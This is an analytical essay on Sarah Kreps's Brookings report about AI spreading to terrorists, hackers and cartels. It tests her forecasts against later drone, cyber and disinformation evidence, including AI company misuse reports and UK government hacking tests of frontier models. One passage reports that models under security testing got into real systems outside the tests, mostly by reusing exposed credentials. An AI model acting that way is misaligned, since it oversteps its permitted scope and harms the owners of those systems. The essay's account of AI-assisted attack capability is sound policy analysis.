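# Sarah Kreps on the spread of AI capabilities to nonstate actors

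## What does Kreps's report argue, and what led her to write it?

In *Democratizing Harm*, published in November 2021 by the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that cheap commercial artificial intelligence (AI) lets terrorists, hackers and drug traffickers do things that a few years earlier required a state or a state's backing. The report examines diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developers to other states, groups and individuals. Kreps traces AI's spread from governments and large firms to people likely to do harm with it, then asks what democratic governments can do, since she thinks bans will not work.

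### From the Predator to GPT-2

Kreps came to the subject through her work on drones. She was an active-duty US Air Force officer from 1999 to 2003 and a reservist until 2006, serving partly at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Her biography at Brookings, where she is a nonresident senior fellow, also lists a Georgetown doctorate, a professorship at Cornell University and two books on drones, from 2014 and 2016. She spent 2013–14 as a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, which may help explain why she uses nuclear weapons as her standard of comparison.

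Her drone scholarship was fairly sceptical. In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) examined six settings in which drones might change outcomes, from war between states to domestic repression. They concluded that the drones of the day were not game changing in the way nuclear weapons had been, largely because air defences could shoot them down. In the journal article behind that essay, *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, they argued that claims that drones would soon remake warfare were unwarranted.

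Militant groups were a partial exception. A small drone carrying explosives is roughly as accurate as a suicide bomber, but the group can use it without losing a member, and it can fly over barriers that would stop a truck. The three also thought that swarms, stealth and speed could make later drones far more consequential. The 2021 report is therefore less of a reversal than it looks, because Kreps already believed that cheap drones suited militants and was now adding software to the argument.

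Kreps's work with language models began in 2019. Her Fortune essay *OpenAI asked me to assess GPT-2 before its release* (Kreps, 2026) describes a workshop at a Washington think tank where the AI company OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write more of it). OpenAI meant the presentation as a demonstration, but Kreps had foreign interference in the 2016 US election in mind and followed up with the company to warn that somebody could use such a model for large-scale misinformation campaigns. OpenAI then took her on as an early academic collaborator to study whether machine-written political text could fool its readers. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) corroborates the collaboration, naming Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell as research partners.

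In the essay, Kreps says the Predator drone primed her to look for misuse. She had watched it go from a surveillance platform to an armed aircraft that the US military came to treat as the answer to everything, and she wondered whether text generators, which began as a research experiment, would go the same way. She offers this explanation with seven years of hindsight, but it fits the 2021 report, where she repeatedly asks who else will use a tool built for one purpose. The immediate occasion for the report was an offer from Chris Meserole, whom she thanks in her acknowledgements for the chance to write about AI and nonstate actors for Brookings.

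### The argument

Kreps starts with nuclear weapons. Building one takes large amounts of money, natural resources and scientific expertise, which only a wealthy and capable state can bring together. The powerful states that have the technology also have strong reasons to keep others from getting it. This makes the barrier to entry, meaning the money, equipment and skill a group needs before it can use a technology at all, very high. Kreps gives the concentration of nuclear technology in a few states that guard it as one reason no terrorist group has a bomb.

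Kreps argues that AI has no such protection. Firms and universities do most of the development, mostly for purposes unrelated to national security. By her figures, autonomous vehicles alone attracted about $7.7 billion, roughly a tenth of global investment in AI, while the whole US defence sector was projected to spend $4 billion on AI research and development in 2020. Some AI algorithms are open source, so anyone can copy and adapt the code. Prices are also falling. She cites the cost of getting a trained system to classify 10,000 images with better than 93 percent accuracy, which dropped steeply within a short period.

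On the demand side, Kreps begins with the state's monopoly, at least in principle, on the use of force. Nonstate groups rarely have tanks or aircraft and have to do more with less. AI suits them because it is what political scientists call an enabling technology, one that improves other tools rather than being a weapon itself. She takes the idea from Michael Horowitz, her co-author on drones, who likens AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Kreps describes a multiplier effect in which AI makes a crude drone deadlier, helps a hacker find weak systems sooner, and lets a propagandist produce more text that readers will believe. Groups with fewer people and less money should therefore want AI more.

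Kreps describes two ways a nonstate group can get AI. It can buy or download commercial products, which often work off the shelf, with little or no modification. If a military developed the system, the group has to steal it or cultivate ties with one of the main producers. Kreps illustrates the danger of the military route with China and Russia. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened a research institute in Russia in 2017 and an AI laboratory there in 2020. She reasons that such partnerships make AI cheaper for both countries and produce technology that could reach nonstate groups through exports or black markets. That is possible, but she names no group that got anything from the Huawei venture, and a corporate research office is quite different from a channel for supplying weapons. Most of her argument rests on the commercial route.

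### What counts as AI, and who counts as a nonstate actor

Kreps defines AI as a machine's ability to learn from experience, adjust to new inputs and perform human-like tasks. She distinguishes narrow AI, which does specific, limited jobs (her examples are the voice assistants Alexa and Siri), from strong AI, which would match the range of human thought. She regarded strong AI as still speculative, and her argument depends only on narrow AI.

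That definition is stricter than it may appear because it requires learning. Horowitz points out that a robot under a human pilot's remote control does not qualify as AI, however sophisticated it is. He also distinguishes automated systems, which follow steps a programmer set in advance, from autonomous ones, which have some freedom in how they reach a goal. Many of the drones in Kreps's report are remotely piloted or follow a preset route. They are relevant because they show that armed groups want cheap flying weapons, but they are not examples of armed groups using AI.

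Kreps defines a nonstate actor as any actor without direct ties to a government. That would include corporations, newspapers and the Red Cross, so she narrows the definition to actors that might act maliciously. These range from individuals, such as a lone hacker or a lone attacker, to loose collectives, such as the hacking group Anonymous, to more organised groups, such as terrorist groups, insurgencies, militias and paramilitaries. They also include drug traffickers.

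The line between state and nonstate actors is not always clear, as Kreps is aware. Some hacking groups work for governments that would rather not admit it, and one of her main battlefield examples involves forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government, which she concedes is not technically a nonstate actor. A militia that receives its weapons from a patron state has not overcome the barrier to entry by itself.

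Kreps sorts the harms into three domains. On the battlefield, AI could automate drone strikes or skilled work such as sniping, making it easier to assassinate a particular person or target a minority. In cyberspace, it could help attackers find vulnerable systems and people. The third domain is misinformation (false or misleading content) and disinformation (such content spread with intent to deceive). Her concerns there are synthetic text and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos generated by AI. For each domain, she looks at how the technology works, why a group would want it, and which groups have used it or might.

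Kreps does not treat surveillance and facial recognition as a separate category, though other analysts had written about their spread, because facial recognition can be built into other technologies, such as robots. That reason alone seems a bit hasty, since the same is true of language models, which appear in both her cyber and disinformation sections. The choice makes more sense if her domains are read as places where harm happens, since facial recognition is then a technique that can be used in an assassin's drone or by a blackmailer. Surveillance fits this reading less well, because a cartel that tracks border patrols benefits from the tracking even if it never uses a weapon, though Kreps does cover that example under drones.

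### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Kreps writes that AI technologies "present a much greater threat" than nuclear weapons because they are easier to acquire. As stated, this does not follow, because ease of acquisition affects how many people might do harm but not how much harm each can do, and one nuclear weapon can destroy a city. To rank the two threats, she would have to weigh the number of likely users against the damage per use, which she does not attempt. Since the surrounding passage is about proliferation, her claim could be read more modestly as saying that AI is much harder to contain than nuclear technology was. That claim is much easier to defend and is enough to support the rest of her argument.

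Kreps also compares building a nuclear weapon from scratch with mostly acquiring AI that others have already built. Horowitz distinguishes between developing AI and acquiring it. Training an advanced algorithm can require a lot of expensive computing hardware, which raises the barrier to entry. Once trained, the algorithm is software that runs on far less computing power and spreads easily. So Kreps overstates the case when she writes that developing AI does not take specialised scientific knowledge. The overstatement may not matter much for her argument, because a terrorist group does not need to train its own image-recognition system.

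Using a component well is harder than acquiring it. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depends on what it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. His best example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but was so attached to its battleships that it saw the planes mainly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies worked out that a carrier was a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed, even though it had plenty of ships and aircraft.

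An armed group that downloads an image-recognition program is in a similar position on a smaller scale. It has to adapt the program to its targets, fit it to a drone, and keep it all working when an enemy interferes. Horowitz notes that military systems in the field may need more hardening than civilian products against electronic warfare, hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). He also thinks some of the most important military uses, such as software that coordinates an entire battle, may have no civilian equivalent to copy. Kreps's partial reply is that online tutorials and ready-made kits lower both the skill required and the price. A video can teach someone to assemble a device, but the device may still fail under fire.

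Part of adoption capacity theory supports Kreps's comparison, though. Horowitz argues that large, established militaries are often bad at absorbing disruptive technology because it threatens the people at the top. He mentions the US Air Force, where fighter pilots dominate and enthusiasm for drones has been limited. A young militia has no such established group to resist the change. Horowitz was writing about states, so extending his theory to insurgents is an inference, but it is probably the best support his work offers for her comparison.

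The argument that AI multiplies what nonstate actors can do has a gap, because governments can use AI too. If AI doubles what both a terrorist cell and the police can do, the cell gains little advantage. Horowitz also allows that the high price of computing could favour actors who are already rich. The "asymmetric advantages" that Kreps predicts require the weaker side to gain more than the stronger one, either because it adapts faster or because attack takes fewer resources than defence. She briefly discusses this for cyberattacks, where she expects attackers to stay ahead of defenders who have the same tools, but she offers no measurements of their lead.

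### What kind of evidence she offers

Kreps wrote a survey for policymakers. Its 66 endnotes mostly cite news stories, think-tank papers, government documents and some academic articles, and she builds on earlier analyses of nonstate actors and the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. She collected no new data, ran no experiments and attached no probabilities to her expectations. The incidents she describes come from other people's reporting. They show that something has happened at least once, or that a group has shown interest, but not how common it is.

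This makes the forecasts hard to check. She calls greater use of drones and AI-enabled autonomy by nonstate actors "almost inevitable" but gives no date or quantity, so either a single crude attack or a worldwide wave would seem to prove her right. She closes by modestly describing the report as a first step in mapping the threat, meant to help frame questions for others to answer.

### The 2022 restatement

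Three months later, Kreps made the case again in a Brookings commentary, *Cascading chaos*, written with Richard Li, her research assistant on the 2021 report. It belongs to the Brookings series *Nonstate armed actors and illicit economies in 2022* (2022), whose contents list dates it 1 February 2022. This version is shorter and in some respects better. It covers the same three domains and again compares AI with nuclear weapons, but says only that AI has a lower barrier to entry and is harder to control. It omits the line about a much greater threat. It also no longer includes theft among the ways to acquire AI, leaving commercial products and exports from states.

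In 2021 Kreps called battlefield automation the most prominent application of AI, but in 2022 she and Li identified online misinformation and disinformation as the area where AI can most amplify existing harm. They argue that propagandists working by hand soon run short of original text that reads like a native speaker's, and that large language models remove that limit.

The commentary's most useful claim is that AI is "not creating but amplifying and accelerating the threat" in all three domains. It adds that drones were already spreading and "did not need AI". This is a weaker thesis than the one in the 2021 summary, which says AI gives nonstate groups capabilities that only states and their clients had before. It is also in some tension with the commentary's own remark that such groups are now levelling the playing field with states. But the weaker thesis is easier to test. If AI amplifies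 a threat that already existed, an attack by an armed group that has some AI proves little. The test is whether AI let the group do something more cheaply, more often or better than it could have without it.

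## Have armed groups gained the AI-enabled weapons she expected?

Armed groups have gained drones, but it is harder to say whether they have gained AI weapons. That depends on how much of a drone's operation is automated.

### From a piloted drone to an autonomous weapon

The operator of a piloted drone steers it by remote control, watches its camera feed and decides when to strike. A semi-autonomous drone takes over part of that job. Kreps's example is a surveillance drone that follows a programmed route to record a possible target's daily habits, so that a person can then decide whether to attack. She notes that most battlefield drones have some autonomy of this kind. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. In 2021 Kreps wrote that nobody had yet deployed a drone that did this.

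Only the autonomous weapon clearly needs AI in Kreps's sense of a machine that learns, though she sometimes uses "autonomous" more loosely. She applies the term to the explosive-carrying underwater drones that Hamas tried to use against Israel, but by her own account they relied on GPS navigation, which involves no learning.

In Kreps's account, training a machine to tell combatants from civilians starts with people labelling individuals and objects as combatants, whom a drone may target, or civilians, whom the law protects. A model then trains on the labelled data until it can sort new cases itself, though it will sometimes sort them wrongly. A false positive mistakes a civilian for a combatant, and a false negative mistakes a combatant for a civilian. Developers can make the system more cautious, but then it misses more combatants. Kreps considers false positives more controversial because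 they lead a machine to kill innocent people.

She also argues that even a perfect classifier would not resolve whether a strike is lawful. Suppose a drone correctly identifies someone putting on a suicide vest as a young girl walks past. Programmers could have the drone call off any strike with a child within 25 metres, but that rule might be wrong if the child is carrying a weapon or the bomber is about to attack a school. International humanitarian law forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and it sets no numerical limit that a programmer could code. Better training data would help a machine recognise the girl, but it would not determine how much risk to her the law allows.

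These problems should worry a law-abiding military more than a group willing to kill indiscriminately. Such a group could use a much less accurate classifier, so the errors Kreps describes are a weaker barrier for some of the actors she fears most, an implication she does not develop.

### The evidence she had in 2021

Kreps's main figure comes from *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies* (Haugstvedt and Jacobsen 2020), which searched open sources and databases for armed drone attacks by nonstate actors. It found 440, 433 of them in the Middle East and North Africa. Nearly all dated from August 2016 to March 2020. The groups mostly chose hard targets, such as military positions, over unprotected crowds, and their drones had not caused mass casualties.

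She also cites Islamic State, which flew about 300 drone missions, roughly a third of them armed, in a single month during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. In November 2021 a drone carrying explosives hit the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, and injured seven security officers. Drug cartels, she adds, use drones to move drugs, watch their enemies and kill competitors.

Nothing in Kreps's account of these attacks suggests that they needed AI. In a single passage on cartels, she describes what they already do with drones and then forecasts what AI "could" add, such as finding gaps in border patrols or picking out border agents as targets.

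Kreps also gets a figure wrong when she writes that a US armed drone would cost $22,000, against $650 for the small quadcopters Islamic State was using. Her source is a January 2018 C4ISRNET article, *How $650 drones are creating problems in Iraq and Syria*, in which Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a US defence intelligence official, gives $22,000 as the price of the most expensive drone on Amazon. According to the same article, Predators and Reapers, the American armed drones she presumably has in mind, cost significantly more. The error weakens her case, since the real price gap is far wider than the 34 to 1 she implies. The comparison is odd anyway, because a $650 quadcopter does not do a Reaper's job.

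The article does support her view that cheap drones can matter a lot even without AI. A US special operations officer reported that troops returning from Syria felt they did not control the airspace below 3,500 feet.

Her AI cases mostly involve states. The most detailed is the 2020 killing, apparently by Israel, of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led Iran's nuclear weapons effort. According to Kreps, the Israelis smuggled a machine gun and a robotic mount into Iran. Facial recognition helped identify Fakhrizadeh as his convoy passed, and AI compensated for the delay between the gun and its distant operator, but a person still fired the shot. The operation also needed an intelligence service that could get the weapon into the country and find a closely guarded man, so it is poor evidence of a low barrier to entry.

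The Kargu-2, a Turkish-made quadcopter that can fly under manual control or autonomously, is the closest example of what Kreps expected. Forces of Libya's UN-backed Government of National Accord used it against the rival Libyan National Army in March 2020. A UN panel of experts wrote that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition. This describes the drone's capability, but as Kreps acknowledges, the panel left unclear whether a Kargu-2 ever attacked anyone in its autonomous mode.

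She still writes that the episode "proves nonstate actors are likely interested" in the technology. That claim is too strong, because Turkey supplied the drones and also sent soldiers and intelligence, so the case is weak evidence about groups without a patron.

### How far drones have spread since

The drone half of her forecast has held up very well. *What's driving conflict today* (2025), a review by ACLED, a group that tracks political violence worldwide, counts 469 nonstate armed groups that used drones in attacks in the previous five years. Of these, 58 first did so in 2025. Such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year, including Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria. ACLED also writes of the "democratization" of drone warfare, the word Kreps had used in her title.

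A single attack is enough to put a group on that list, so the figure is a better measure of how widely attacks have spread than of their intensity. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) links JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara), to more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years. It reports 16 drone incidents since 2014 for Islamic State's West Africa Province, and only ten of those were attacks.

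The fullest dataset on the attacks themselves is an update of the one Kreps used. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt 2024) counts 1,122 attacks from 2006 to 2023. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 percent of them, including 431 by the Houthis in Yemen. Much of this total is therefore weak evidence that commercial technology lets groups do without state support.

Most attacks were small. Haugstvedt finds that 79 percent used one drone, though this may be somewhat too high because the dataset lists one drone unless a source says otherwise. Few caused mass casualties. Recorded deaths total 494, an average of 0.79 per attack with a known toll, but at least 200 of them came from two attacks that also involved missiles. Without those two, the average falls to about 0.5.

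Defenders intercepted 37.3 percent of the attacks, up from 21 percent in the 2020 study. The new figure includes the older attacks, so unless Haugstvedt recoded many of them, defenders stopped nearly half of the attacks added since. The two largest attacks in the data, with 17 and 14 Houthi drones, reportedly failed completely.

Haugstvedt places 91.3 percent of attacks in the Middle East and North Africa, but that share is probably misleading. The dataset includes only 27 attacks in Myanmar, where resistance groups have been fighting the military since the 2021 coup. ACLED's *The War From the Sky* records more than 2,100 drone strikes by those groups since December 2021, at over 600 locations. ACLED's count runs about a year and a half longer, which may explain some of the difference, but different inclusion rules must also contribute. Haugstvedt includes only incidents with verifiable details,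 so the dataset lists just 22 attacks in Mexico, although Mexican officials report far more.

Myanmar also supports Kreps's account of how the technology spreads. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones there to commercial components, openly available knowledge, improvised production and loose networks in which groups teach one another. Kreps expected the new technology to favour the weaker side, and in Myanmar it did for about three years, until the military started using it seriously. By July 2025, DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) was reporting that the rebels might even be falling behind. In *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group says he thinks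 the army, with Chinese and Russian support, has reduced the rebels' advantage but not eliminated it.

Armies in the Sahel have not caught up with armed groups' use of drones. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in the Sahel and neighbouring countries between September 2023 and July 2026. Defenders used counter-drone systems against the drones in only ten of them.

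Their most striking case is a March 2026 attack on a military camp at Gao airport in Mali. The Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg rebel group, launched about 25 drones in two waves, flown by 18 human pilots. News coverage called it a swarm, and Lyammouri and Milnes do too, but they explain in a footnote that it does not meet the definitions used by NATO and the US Department of Homeland Security. Those require the drones to be autonomous and to communicate with each other in flight. Satellite images the next day showed no major damage.

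Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the attack took about 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones and a wider team of some 54 people, with preparation possibly starting as early as July 2024. These figures are rough because they are based on Ukrainian training data adjusted for Sahelian conditions, but they suggest that even a cheap drone can require extensive pilot training. JNIM, which carries out the most drone strikes in the region, has shown no new capability in over a year.

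Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones is the main thing holding these groups back, and software would not fix that. AI still looks useful to them, since a real swarm would need far fewer pilots. But the groups have found another way to keep a drone flying when the enemy jams its radio link, which is one of the main benefits of autonomy. The Azawad Liberation Front has drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so the human pilot stays in control without a radio signal that could be jammed.

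### How far AI has spread with them

None of the studies above documents an armed group attacking with machines that picked their own targets or drones that coordinated among themselves. Either would show that AI was spreading to these groups' weapons. The "AI" in the title of the Sahel study refers to the researchers' own simulation of attacks and defences.

The autonomous killings on record come from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes two. In 2024, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said AI identified the targets. In July 2026, an experimental Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy fuel tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near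 people who were sheltering.

The Zaporizhzhia drone steered itself with a commercially available chip, which fits Kreps's view that the important parts are sold openly. It failed in a way she did not discuss, by hitting an obstacle on the way to a target that humans had chosen by category. The drone apparently never mistook a civilian for a combatant.

The best evidence of AI weapons work outside governments comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), covers operations that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One case is close to what Kreps predicted. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), a small group of Russian freelancers used Claude to work on a swarm of attack drones that would choose targets, including people, and detonate without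 human involvement. Anthropic concluded that the group was not directly tied to the Russian government, but the developers claimed funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies, which Anthropic could not verify. If the claim is true, the project was closer to a military contract than to a nonstate group arming itself. The Insider reports no use of the swarm in combat.

The other case is in Yemen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a cell in the north of the country used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers on three missile and rocket programmes. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. The AI helped write a weapon's software rather than choose targets. This is still a form of the multiplier effect Kreps described, and perhaps a more important one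 than she expected, because skilled engineers are among the hardest resources for armed groups to get.

Two cases from one company are weak evidence. Anthropic can see what people type into its models but much less of what they later build, and it cannot see groups that use other firms' models or run one on their own computers. The models are also improving. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models would have been worse at optimising a drone or a missile's software. A failed rocket test in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what a similar cell could do in 2027.

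The lack of confirmed attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an autonomous strike can look just like a piloted one from the ground. Kreps noticed this difficulty with the Kargu-2. In Zaporizhzhia, it took forensic analysis to show that the drone had no link to an operator. Researchers in the Sahel work largely from news reports, social media posts and video that the groups choose to release. An armed group could already have used an autonomous weapon in an attack that was recorded as an ordinary drone strike, though there is no positive evidence that any group has.

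## Has AI made criminals and terrorists more dangerous online?

Criminals have gone further with AI online than armed groups have on the battlefield. Hackers now use it routinely, but mostly in familiar ways. Terrorists use it mainly for propaganda and have achieved little with it so far.

### What Kreps expected of hackers

Kreps expected AI to make cyberattacks cheaper, better targeted, more automated and more convincing. AI can speed up attackers' search for weak points, such as outdated software. It can also write better phishing emails, which trick people into giving away personal information. A language model can tailor each message to its recipient and avoid the stock phrases that alert spam filters and wary readers.

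Her main case is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. The suspected attackers, a group called DarkSide, extorted millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Kreps uses the case to show why such attacks appeal to criminals, but nothing in her account suggests that DarkSide used AI. If anything, the case counts against her claim about barriers to entry, since a new group of apparently veteran criminals did serious damage without using AI, as far as she reports.

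She also writes that nonstate actors already carry out most cyberattacks, either for themselves or for states that want to hide their role. So hacking, unlike building a nuclear weapon, was already within their reach before AI. The weaker thesis from her 2022 commentary, that AI amplifies existing threats, fits cyberattacks better.

### What criminals have done with AI

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how people use their models. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes an extortion campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. This is a much better example for Kreps's argument than Colonial Pipeline, because the attackers used AI and had many victims.

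Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of them used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. Together, the banned users applied AI at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to the final damage. But the figures cover only people Anthropic caught, so they are a poor guide to how many criminals use AI, and a ban does not show that an attack succeeded.

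OpenAI has been more reassuring about its own models. In October 2025, IT Brew (2025) reported that the company saw no evidence of attackers using them to develop new offensive capabilities. That finding is more than a year old and predates the OpenAI models most capable of hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that malicious users typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in an operation. When an attacker uses models from several companies, each company sees only part of the operation.

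Government agencies can see attacks from the victims' side. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had adopted AI tools designed for authorised security testing, which they run on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

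This closely resembles the commercial route to AI that Kreps described in 2021. The attackers took tools built for a legitimate purpose and used them against other people's networks.

The NCSC officials also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. Basic security measures, they said, could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, since software can keep searching a network long after a human hacker would have given up. Martin gives no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear, but the description is much better evidence that AI amplifies existing threats than that it creates a new kind.

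### What the best models can do in tests

AI models have done much more in tests than in any documented crime. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026, a model completed one of these simulations for the first time, on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

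AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

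The conditions favoured the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter a lot, because the NCSC officials found that current AI-driven attacks are easy to detect. A model that succeeds on an unwatched network might get caught on a watched one. The officials also warned that future tools might be stealthier.

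But real networks can also be easier to enter than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, while undergoing security tests, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems outside the tests. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. No criminal was involved, but these incidents make it hard to dismiss the laboratory results as purely artificial.

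How soon criminals get comparable models depends partly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap held, an open-weight counterpart to GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between about March and June 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its result cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps of spring 2026, let alone the later ones.

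Turning the safeguards off therefore seems less artificial. It makes the test a poor guide to what a criminal can do with OpenAI's public service, but a reasonable guide to what a criminal could do with an equally capable model that users can alter.

### Are attackers a step ahead?

Kreps expected attackers to use AI "to stay one step ahead" of defenders. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, largely agrees for the short term. Martin reported in September that Chismon thinks attackers can use AI more freely, and that automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

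The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with her prediction. By late September, software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates for months, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks was announced three weeks later, but it involved familiar weaknesses, so it does not show that attackers had overtaken the people finding new ones.

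Defenders can use the same models on their own systems. AISI spent two weeks using a range of them to search a test version of its research platform for setup mistakes. Its staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Whether attackers are ahead seems to depend on whom they attack. A large software company can use AI to find a flaw and publish a fix before criminals exploit it. A hospital that takes months to install the fix gains nothing from it until then, and its attackers can now find the flaw faster. Horne was warning about organisations like the hospital, since he blamed vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for far too long. Kreps's claim is probably right about such organisations but doubtful as a general rule.

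The balance could also shift quickly. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC's response to the Zero Energy result, Haigh (2026) argues that the progress of the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Kreps had her own experimental evidence on disinformation. She ran three experiments on GPT-2 with Miles McCain and Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, and they published the results as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. In the first, people judged machine-written text against an original news story. The second tested how readers' party loyalties affected their view of AI-generated news, and the third compared the credibility of text from different-sized versions of GPT-2.

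Readers largely could not tell the machine's text from a person's, and partisanship affected how credible they found a story. But reading the text did little to change their views on policy. OpenAI reported an early result from the Cornell research in its 2019 follow-up on GPT-2, in which 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles.

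The result on policy views deserves more attention than Kreps gives it, because readers can find an article believable without changing their minds. In her 2026 Fortune essay, Kreps recalls that GPT-2 could produce "news" indistinguishable from human writing, but does not mention that this "news" barely changed anyone's opinions. The 2021 report also leaves this out, though it warns that nonstate actors could use machine-written disinformation to manipulate a population's views.

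But one exposure to text from a 2019 model is a weak test of what a sustained campaign could do now. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, the terrorism researchers Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke cite several studies as showing that political microtargeting with AI, which tailors messages to very small groups, is both effective and scalable. The GPT-2 experiments are good evidence that machine-written news was already believable before ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that AI propaganda cannot persuade.

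### From deception to distrust

Kreps has since changed her mind about which danger is greater. She writes in Fortune that the spread of AI content now poses a bigger risk by making people more sceptical of everything they encounter than by fooling them. *How AI Threatens Democracy*, her 2023 essay with Douglas Kriner in the Journal of Democracy, had already listed damage to social and political trust as one of three threats from generative AI, alongside threats to democratic representation and accountability.

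Kreps presents this as a threat that turned out differently than she and her colleagues had anticipated, but the idea was already in the 2021 report, though she ranked it differently among the threats. She wrote there that a flood of misleading content does harm whether or not people can spot it, because it makes them doubt the media and grow cynical about democratic institutions.

The new ranking is plausible, but Kreps offers no measurement to support it in the Fortune essay. One would be hard to get because people have many other reasons to distrust what they read.

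The concern about general scepticism also fits awkwardly with Kreps's argument about nonstate actors. Somebody has to run a deception campaign, so it makes sense to ask whether AI has made that easier. But general scepticism can come from anything people generate with AI, including advertisements and jokes. If scepticism is now the main danger, terrorists and hackers are only a small part of the cause.

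*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, points out that terrorists may benefit from a fake even if people don't believe it. Confusion or outrage may be enough, especially just after an attack, when facts are scarce. The brief gives an example from 2013 that didn't involve AI. After the Boston Marathon bombing, amateur investigators online wrongly named a university student as a suspect, and the claim spread through social and traditional media.

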